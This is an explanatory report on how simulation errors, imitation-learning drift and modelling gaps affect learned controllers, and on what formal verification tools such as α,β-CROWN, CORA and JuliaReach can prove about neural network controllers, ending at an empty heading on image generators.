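A car model whose drag term suits still air leaves out gusts and the wake of a lorry ahead. The omission matters more for light aircraft and drones. Turbulence is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to quite different flows, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust.

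According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model motors as responding immediately and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, don't respond to very small commands and have play in their gears. Manufacturers add filters and protective limits that customers often can't inspect. In a mobile robot, battery voltage drops under heavy load, so the motors weaken when the most power is required. Wear and heat change all of this over time, so a model that fitted the machine when it was new may become inaccurate.

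The benchmark's network receives true distances, but a simulator that includes sensors has to model the sensors too. Simple simulators use an idealised camera without lens flare. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, whose reflections are hard to simulate because they depend on a surface's material and angle. Rain also scatters the pulses, and dirt on a lens hides the same part of every image. Many simulators replace such effects with random noise of a fixed size, but real sensor errors depend on the scene and persist from one reading to the next. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several self-driving companies, reports that engineers find some effects, including lighting and shadows, costly or difficult to reproduce.

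Other people are probably the hardest part to model, since no equation describes their behavior. Simulators usually give them preset movements and a few basic reactions. The benchmark's lead driver is even simpler and brakes at a constant rate whatever happens behind. A network trained among simulated people can learn to exploit their behavior. For instance, if simulated drivers always give way, it may learn that pushing in is safe.

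Researchers have studied some of these causes more than others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) classifies 235 studies of mismatch in driving tests and shows that most of the work focuses on traffic scenes and perception. The methods proposed in 99 of the studies leave out steering, brakes and vehicle motion. Two studies model the computer's timing, three use a chamber that makes artificial rain or fog, and one compares how people drive in a real car and in virtual reality.

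### How a small error grows

Suppose a model and a real plant start in the same state and receive the same commands. Let $d$ be the distance between their states. It grows for two reasons. The model's rate of change is wrong by up to $w$, and once the two states differ, they also move differently, which widens the separation at a rate of up to $L$ times $d$. So

$$\dot d \le L\,d + w, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d(T) \le \frac{w}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right).$$

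With $w = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the bound is about 0.17 at $T = 1$ s, 14.7 at $T = 5$ s and 2,200 at $T = 10$ s. Improving the model enough to halve $w$ halves the bound at any given time, but the bound then reaches 14.7 only 0.7 s later.

These values fit a simple car. If acceleration depends only on the command, then $L = 1$ for position and speed in metres and seconds, and a road that drops 1 m in every 100 m adds about 0.1 m/s² of acceleration. A model that assumes a flat road would put the car 1.25 m too far back after 5 s, and 0.5 m/s too slow. The bound of 14.7 is correct but more than ten times the actual error, because it has to hold for every system with this $w$ and $L$. A pole balanced on its end can come much closer to the bound, since a small lean keeps growing.

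Good feedback can bring nearby trajectories back together. $L$ is then negative, and the error levels off at $w/|L|$, or 0.1 for $L = -1$, which is why rough models are good enough for much everyday control. Contact can make the error worse, because the forces jump at the moment of touching and there may be no finite $L$. For example, one reach for a cup can end with the cup in the hand, and a nearly identical reach can end with it on the floor.

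To make a proof apply to a real plant, engineers usually add an allowance, $w$. The tool must then show that the requirement holds for every plant whose rate of change stays within $w$ of the model's. The difficulty is choosing $w$. Suppose an ego car tries to hold its speed, but its true acceleration differs from the model's by up to $w$ for the full 5 s. The car could travel an extra $12.5w$ metres and end up going $5w$ faster, which raises the required gap by $7w$. From the least favourable start it has about 15 m to spare, so the proof works for $w$ up to about 0.77 m/s².

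That covers a gentle slope but not ice, where a command of −3 m/s² might produce only −1 m/s², an error of 2. With $w = 2$ the allowance uses up 39 m and the proof fails, partly because the allowance lets ice push the car forward when nobody is braking. With $w = 0.7$ the proof succeeds, but it doesn't apply to a car on ice. A network that corrects its speed could tolerate a larger $w$ than this hand calculation suggests, but the choice would still be between an allowance so wide that proofs fail for cars that are in fact safe and one too narrow for the proofs to be true of the real plant.

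Engineers can ease the dilemma by describing the error more precisely, for example as a limit on braking. They can also exclude ice from the operational design domain, but then something has to detect ice. Either way, the figures have to come from measurements, and the largest measured error may not be the largest possible.

### Inputs that depend on earlier outputs

A learned controller adds another error that can grow. Developers often train one by imitation, fitting a network to recordings of what an expert saw and did. They then test it on recordings not used in training. If the controller drives a car, the car in those recordings is always where the expert put it. When the network drives, its own small errors take the car elsewhere. This changes how often each input occurs, and therefore the failure rate, so accuracy on recorded data does not bound the network's error in use.

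Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the network departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on situations the expert gets into, and a bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case a single mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong as well. A mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then costs up to $T - t + 1$, and the expected total is at most

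$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. The cruise control makes 50 decisions in 5 s. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a test on recordings shows one wrong decision in every two runs, while the worst case in the loop is an average of about 13 per run.

The known remedy is to collect training data in the situations the network gets itself into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The network drives while an expert records the right action at each moment. Developers add these examples to the training set, retrain the network and repeat. The total error then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that the expert could recover from any one mistake with limited further error.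 The experiments included a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where crashes do no harm, but on a real road a partly trained network would have to make its mistakes in traffic.

The $\varepsilon T^2$ result also assumes that the network usually matches the expert exactly. This is reasonable for a choice between left and right, but an acceleration can take any value in a range, and a network almost never matches the expert's exactly. $\varepsilon$ is then close to 1, and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far apart the actions are, and proves that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

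This can happen even in a stable plant, where disturbances die away on their own. The proof assumes that the imitator's action is a smooth function of the current state, perhaps with some fixed noise added, and that the learner does not know the plant's dynamics. Under these assumptions, the recordings fit two different plants, and an imitator that matches the expert closely enough on the recordings will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of one such plant, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than every imitator tested.

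The result rules out a general guarantee from recordings alone, but it does not predict how an ordinary car will behave, because they built that plant to be difficult. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and committing to several actions at a time reduced it in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

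### Simulated and real runs side by side

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands, trained on nearly 180,000 examples from the real car. The other used conventional software to find obstacles with a depth sensor and plan a path around them. They also ran the real car in two hybrid set-ups, one with fully simulated sensor data and one with virtual objects inserted into real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit something or left the lane.

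| Test | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-based system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-based system, hard course, given true obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | not tested | not tested |

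The simulation made the camera network look worse than it was on the hard course and better than it was in the unfamiliar room. With so few runs, only the first row shows a gap between simulation and reality that is clearly more than chance. The last row helps to locate the fault in the second. The depth-based system never failed once the planner received the true obstacle positions, so the cause was perception, and the simulated sensor had been too good. The simulated steering was also wrong, with a left-turn radius 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m, possibly because someone had tuned the simulated car on right turns. Even so, the simulated and real paths stayed close together when perception was perfect.

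*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five robot-arm controllers on 45 matched table layouts, both in simulation and on a low-cost real arm. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. No controller had been trained on real data from that set-up, and each used the same weights in both settings.

| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
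|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that calls Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the simulation overstated success by 9 to 31 percentage points. Much of the trouble on the bin tasks came from one wrong parameter, the bin's weight. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place.

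Hickok concludes that a simulated success rate should be treated as an upper limit on the real one. That fits these five controllers, but other simulators underestimate real success. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one comparison, and in *SimFoundry* (2026) a controller that stacked dishes in every real trial succeeded in only 34% of simulated ones.

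Simulators also do not always rank controllers in the same order as real tests do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with reality for five controllers, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. A little extra training inside the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88. Each controller had only five real runs per task and condition, so noise in the real results may explain some of the disagreement.

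Simulated results seem to match real ones least well on tasks that depend on delicate contact or soft materials. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates fell from 0.96 to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.24 for a conventional simulator on a rope-routing task.

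A reliable ranking helps a developer choose between two controllers, but a safety claim requires the failure rate itself, which simulators have both overestimated and underestimated.

### Plants and simulators learned from data

Engineers can also train a network on the difference between what the equations predict and what the plant does, then add its output to the equations' prediction. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026) reports that this cut the root-mean-square error in a quadrotor drone's predicted acceleration from 0.603 to 0.173 on test flights. The flights were simulated, and the effect missing from the equations was drag computed with a standard formula, so real air would be a harder test. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) models the airflow between drones flying close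 together. Without a simplified physical model to build on, the network sometimes predicted straight-line acceleration about as well as the combined model, but its errors in rotation were much larger.

Such corrections can make a model much more accurate on average, but the growth bound depends on the largest error in any state the system might reach, and an average over test flights does not give that. With these corrections, the plant model is also a learned component, and its training examples are as incomplete a specification as the controller's.

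Some developers replace the whole simulator with a network called a world model. It takes recent camera images and a proposed action, and predicts what the camera will see next, so nobody has to write equations for rope or friction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores in the world model correlated strongly with real performance on four tasks, but were slightly higher than on the robot.

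World models tend to predict success when the real robot would fail, probably because they train mostly on successful demonstrations. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The instruction given to the world model stated that the lift failed, but the predicted video shows the robot lifting the carton cleanly. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest controllers, which made weak and strong controllers look more alike.

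In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models on 484 sequences of robot actions that had failed when executed in a conventional simulator. A released world model gave 79% of them a success score above 0.5, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. After further training that included verified failures, four versions of the model scored between 30% and 43% of the failed sequences above 0.5. But the version with the lowest figure also marked 38% of successful sequences as failures, up from about 31%. On another set of tasks, only 2.5% of failures received a high score, but the model also marked 99% of successes as failures.

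Accurately predicting a robot's success rate is not enough to diagnose a hazard. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found errors in their predictions of how and when failures would happen, even in the model that tracked success rates best. In one case, the robot failed while putting an object down, but the model predicted a failure while carrying it. An engineer who relied on that prediction would try to fix the wrong part of the movement.

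## What can be proved about a neural network controller and the system it steers?

A proof can cover all of the cruise control's permitted starts at once, while a simulator runs one case at a time. In the usual method, a program takes a range of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every output. If that range contains no forbidden values, the requirement holds. Otherwise the question stays open, because the computed range may be wider than the true one. Most of the effort in this field goes into narrowing the computed ranges while still guaranteeing that they contain every output.

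### Three neurons by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and an output neuron:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. A graph shows that this holds, because $y$ is 0 until $x = 0$, climbs to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to prove such a requirement another way.

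The simplest method uses interval bounds. As $x$ runs from −1 to 1, $h_1$ stays between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on $y$ combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, which gives 1. The lower bound combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives $0 - 2 \times 0.5 = -1$. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the requirement.

The subtraction makes the computed range wider than the true one because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons sharing an input. $h_1$ equals 1 only when $x = 1$, and $h_2$ equals 0 only when $x$ is at most 0.5, so no input produces both. In a deep network the same thing happens at every layer, and the ranges can soon become too wide to use.

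Linear bounds keep the connection to $x$. Each neuron gets two straight lines instead of two numbers, one that never rises above its output and one that never falls below it. If a ReLU's input $z$ runs from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\beta z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \beta \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For the small network this gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \ge \beta(x-0.5)$. With $\beta = 1/4$,

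$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\cdot\frac{1}{4}\,(x-0.5) \;=\; 0.75.$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The same method gives a lower bound of −0.5. The computed range has shrunk from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.75], but this is still not good enough, because the true range is [0, 0.5].

The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. With $\beta = 0$ the upper bound would be 1, no better than the interval, and with $\beta = 1$ it would be 3, so good verifiers search for the slopes that give the tightest result. Tightness also depends on where the calculation begins. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that working forwards from the input fixes each layer's lines without regard to later layers, so the looseness builds up. Working backwards from the output, as in the sum above, takes the later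 layers into account and often gives much tighter bounds for a moderate amount of extra computation.

### Splitting, and why the exact problem is hard

The remaining looseness comes from neurons that are off (zero) for some inputs and on for others. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ removes most of it. Between −1 and 0, both hidden neurons are off and $y$ is exactly 0. Between 0 and 1, $h_1$ is exactly $x$, so only $h_2$ needs bounding lines. Its input now runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and with $\beta = 1/2$ the bounds on $y$ are 0 and 0.5. Both halves meet the requirement, which completes the proof.

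In branch-and-bound, the program computes bounds on the network's output over the whole input range, splits the range if the bounds don't settle whether the requirement holds, and repeats this for each unsettled piece. If it finds an input that violates the requirement, running the network on that input shows that the requirement doesn't hold. The program can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This suits images better because they have too many inputs to divide up. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU.

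Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and no known method avoids this growth in general. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) reports that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. For such problems, a proposed solution is quick to check (here, by running the network on the supposed counterexample), but every known method of finding one or ruling one out can become impractically slow as the problem grows. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the competition for verifying networks in isolation, turns logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into networks that have a counterexample only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

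NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how long a particular controller will take to verify. Tran and Xiang describe an early tool that could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have 300 neurons each, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns of neurons being on or off. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 s for each. Engineers still have no guarantee that a tool will finish, and if it times out, they know no more about the network's safety than before.

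### What the tools settled in 2026

Eleven teams, most of them from universities, entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It is developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. Vibecheck came second, having settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third on points, having settled 2,679.

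The totals hide large differences between kinds of network. The table shows the share of questions that each of these tools settled in eight of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark (questions) | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (80) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Safety certificates for controllers (12) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
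| ACAS Xu collision avoidance (186) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers (200) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35% |
| Traffic signs (45) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (200) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 79% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet photographs (200) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 89% | 55% |
| VGG-16 photographs (18) | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

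The two leading tools settled every question about small controllers with a handful of inputs. The image benchmarks mostly test something narrower, whether any sufficiently small change to a particular image can alter the network's output. On the traffic-sign benchmark, the tools found counterexamples but no proofs of safety.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, answered every question about the largest network, VGG-16, probably because some of the questions allow a change to only one pixel. Others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The tool needed less than 30 s for each of the first 15 questions and over 17 minutes for each of the last three. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet the tool left 77 of 200 questions about them undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear step than a ReLU network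 does, and straight lines fit some of these badly.

The percentages also depend on how the proposers picked their questions. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they first removed everything that a basic version of the linear method could prove. The results show which tool is stronger, but they don't measure what share of an engineer's own questions a tool would answer.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this reduces its accuracy. A contributor from RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way. One of them, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, was right on 83.5% of unaltered images, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a version trained against changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, the verifier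 ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

A "proved" verdict may be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample, but the competition accepts a claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, one of the lower-placed entries, samples a network and searches for its extreme outputs. Its developer calls its claims of safety "high-confidence but unsound". It still scored full marks on two benchmarks because its guesses there were correct. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions in about a second each, while the next best tool proved 123. This may be a breakthrough, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed because the people who proposed the questions had already removed nearly every one with a findable counterexample. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition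 as incorrect.

α,β-CROWN had one such answer and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none, which is reassuring given how many questions they settled. The organisers' long-term aim is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. A safety engineer has more need of such a proof than the competition does, because on a real controller there may be no rival tool to expose a mistake.

### Closing the loop

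None of these bounds yet says anything about where a car ends up. For that, the verifier has to follow the network and the plant together, enclosing the reachable set (all the states the system can get into) one control period at a time. For the cruise control it goes like this:

1. Begin with the starting set, which contains every permitted combination of positions and speeds for the two cars.
2. Work out the range of distances and speeds the network could receive, and use linear bounds to enclose every acceleration it could command.
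3. Advance the plant equations by 0.1 s for every state in the set and every command in the enclosure, holding each command constant. The result has to include the states in between as well as those at the end, because the gap rule applies at every moment.
4. Check the enclosure against the gap rule, take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat until 5 s have passed, 50 periods in all.

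If the enclosure stays clear of the forbidden states throughout, the rule holds from every permitted starting state. The method has the same weakness as interval bounds, but the effect is worse here because each period starts from the previous one's overestimate. Consider a plant with one state $x$, between −1 and 1, and a controller that commands a velocity of $-x$. After one 0.1 s period the state is $x - 0.1x = 0.9x$, so the true range shrinks by a tenth every period. A program that stores the state and the command as separate intervals must allow for $x = 1$ together with a command of $+1$, so the range it computes grows by a tenth every period. After 50 periods the true range is about ±0.005 and the computed one is about ±117.

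Practical tools therefore express both the state and the command in terms of the same starting values. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. CROWN-Reach, which shares developers with α,β-CROWN, combines these polynomials with linear bounds on the network, so terms can cancel as they did for the three neurons. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, another kind of set with the same advantage.

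When the enclosure still grows too much, the tool splits the starting set and follows each piece separately. It can analyze the pieces in parallel, but their number grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Halving each variable's range gives 16 pieces for the four uncertain variables in the cruise control and 64 for six. Dividing each range into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four variables and a million for six.

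### Certificates with no time limit

A reachability proof stops at its time horizon, and the cruise control's is 5 s. A barrier certificate can cover all future time without following any trajectory. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state. If $g(x)$ is the state one control period after $x$, the function must satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every permitted starting state,}\\
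&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe state,}\\
&B(g(x)) \le 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The system starts where $B$ is at most zero and is still there at the end of every sampling period, so it is never in an unsafe state at a sampling moment. For a sampled controller, the proof must also cover the motion between samples. If the controller acts continuously, it is enough to show that $B$ is decreasing wherever it equals zero.

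For a car approaching a parked lorry, one candidate is the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance it has left. With speed $v$, remaining distance $d$ and a braking rate of 5 m/s²,

$$B = \frac{v^2}{10} - d.$$

At 30 m/s, $B$ reaches zero 90 m from the lorry. A collision makes $d$ negative and therefore $B$ positive. Differentiating $B$ shows that it falls as long as the moving car brakes harder than 5 m/s². If the controller brakes this hard whenever $B = 0$, the car can never hit the lorry. This reduces a claim about all future positions to a claim about the network's output on one set of states, which is the kind of claim that tools for isolated networks check well.

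The example ignores the lag and the 0.1 s hold of the cruise control. With those included, the car would still be moving too fast when $B$ reached zero, so $B$ would also have to depend on acceleration and trigger braking earlier. Finding a suitable function by hand soon becomes impractical, so developers often train a second network as the certificate. They then combine the plant, the controller and the certificate into one formula and use a verifier to check its sign. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, they can add that state to the training data and try again.

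Li and colleagues use the same approach for Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a resting point. Such a function is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and its value decreases at every step. The drone benchmark in the table contains questions of this kind. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to a learned approximation of a simplified drone, and extending them to the original equations requires a bound on the approximation error. The benchmark on safety certificates had 12 questions, and three tools each proved six and refuted six. The refutations show that a trained certificate can look convincing and still fail somewhere.

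Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The last condition must hold at every state where $B$ is at most zero, including many that the system would never reach, and a safe controller may violate it at those states. A proof for all time also needs its assumptions to hold for all time. In traffic, that means allowing for anything the car ahead might do, not just for it braking gently once.

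### Twelve closed loops

The closed-loop competition, ARCH-COMP26, took place in July 2026 with four tools and 12 benchmarks. All four tools proved that the cruise control obeys its gap rule. Sasaki and colleagues report times of 0.12 s for immrax, 0.5 s for JuliaReach, 2.9 s for CROWN-Reach and 3.2 s for CORA. However, immrax solved a slightly different problem because it treats the network as updating continuously, and this difference changed the verdict on the pendulum. The table shows the other three tools' results on selected benchmarks.

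| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training aimed at robustness | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
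| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor drone | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | no result | undecided |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start. CORA took 33 s to verify the controller. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers cut each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller works from everywhere in the full set, so the difficulty seems to come from the verification method rather than the drone.

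Cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth, was harder still. Only CORA proved the requirement, and only for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified, or about 2.6% of the specified volume. The network issues a command every 0.02 s and the requirement extends to 10 s, so the enclosure has to stay tight enough over 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the overestimates build up.

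Spacecraft docking looks easy by comparison, with a simple plant and 40 control periods. The requirement is that the approaching craft's speed stays below a limit that tightens as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}.$$

Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of this rule, but a hand calculation suggests another reason. The least favourable start has a speed of 0.396 m/s at a distance of 99 m, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. This is within 2% of the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure will exceed it at once. JuliaReach did prove the requirement when its developers halved the permitted starting velocities, which reduced the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s, below the limit at any distance.

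The obstacle-avoiding robot shows how much depends on training. Both of its controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one of them on sets of states instead of single states. CORA's time fell from 412 s to 2.3 s, and JuliaReach went from failure to a proof in under 8 s. A robust controller can still fail its requirement, though. In the double pendulum benchmark, three tools found a violation by the "more robust" of two controllers. (Its requirement was also stricter, so this isn't a fair comparison between the two.)

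Refutations were generally quick. All three tools in the table showed within 7 s that the airplane's controller violates its requirement. Refuting a requirement takes only one initial state from which the system violates it. CORA and JuliaReach rigorously enclose the run from that state, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors, while CROWN-Reach only simulates it.

The benchmarks' networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs or uses a camera. These networks are far smaller than those in VNN-COMP, and the difference is a fair measure of how much difficulty the plant and the repeated feedback add. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier, and the verdicts of the four returning tools have hardly changed since. The main improvement was in speed. For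 example, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum went from 40 minutes to 14.

### What the cruise control proof is worth

Four tools have verified that the cruise control keeps its distance, and there is no reason to doubt the result. But the requirement looks easy to meet. Based on how far each car travels, an ego car that simply kept its speed would meet it with about 15 m to spare.

The lead car starts at 32 m/s or slightly more. Its commanded acceleration is −2 m/s², and because of the lag its actual acceleration is $-2(1 - e^{-2t})$ if one ignores drag. Integrating twice gives the distance it travels in 5 s:

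$$32 \times 5 - 5^2 + 5 - 0.5 \;\approx\; 139.5 \text{ m}.$$

Drag reduces the distance by another half metre. An ego car that keeps its highest starting speed of 30.2 m/s covers 151 m. The gap therefore shrinks by about 12 m, from at least 79 m to at least 67 m, which is still more than the 52 m the rule requires.

A network that responded to the lead car's braking with a steady acceleration of 0.8 m/s² would still satisfy the requirement from every permitted start. After 5 s, the ego car would be travelling at about 34 m/s and the lead car at 23 m/s. The gap would be about 59 m, and the rule requires 57 m at that speed. If the cars kept accelerating and braking at these rates, they would collide less than four seconds later.

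The proof is sound and rules out a network that accelerates hard towards a braking car, but it does not establish that the network brakes. The 15 m margin also helps to explain why the tools finish so fast, since even a rather loose enclosure stays clear of the forbidden region, whereas the docking problem leaves almost no room. Engineers can catch a requirement as undemanding as the braking-car one with little effort by trying it on a deliberately bad controller before attempting a proof.

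Changing only the lead car's braking to 8 m/s², about the limit on dry asphalt, would make the scenario harder. The lead car would then stop after roughly 79 m. After 5 s, an ego car that kept its speed from the least favourable start would be 7 m behind the stationary lead car and still travelling at 30 m/s. The network would have to brake early and hard to satisfy the gap rule.

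## Can a proof cover a component that sees through a camera?

The proofs about the cruise control start from a range of distances and speeds, because its network receives those numbers directly. If the distance came from a camera, a verifier would have to start from a set of images, and nobody knows how to write down the set of all images in which a car is 80 m ahead.

### The missing specification

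We have no usable formula for the image a camera will record in a given situation. Geometry predicts where the corners of the car ahead will appear, but the pixel values also depend on its paint, the sun, dirt on the lens and everything else in view. We also have no precise requirement to prove, because "detect every pedestrian" would need a pixel-level definition of a pedestrian, and nobody has one. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for an aircraft on the ground. Listing the inputs the aircraft's network might receive would require defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

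Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP avoid the problem by starting from one photograph and letting each pixel change slightly, for example by 2/255 of the brightness range. That set is easy to define, but it leaves out most of what happens to real images. A cloud that dims the scene by 10% changes a white pixel by about 25/255. If the camera turns a little, pixels along the edge of a lane marking can go from black to white. A verifier could allow larger changes, but because each pixel can change independently, it would then have to cover a huge number of images that no camera would record. A network's answer can also be robust but wrong, since a network that misses a pedestrian in a photograph may miss the same pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

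*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) replaces pixel changes with geometric ones, which gives a map from states to images that a verifier can bound. Katz and colleagues doubt that an exact map of this kind exists for complicated real scenes. According to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), the usual workaround is to approximate the perception system so that the proof can use positions and speeds instead of pixels.

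### An image generator in front of the network

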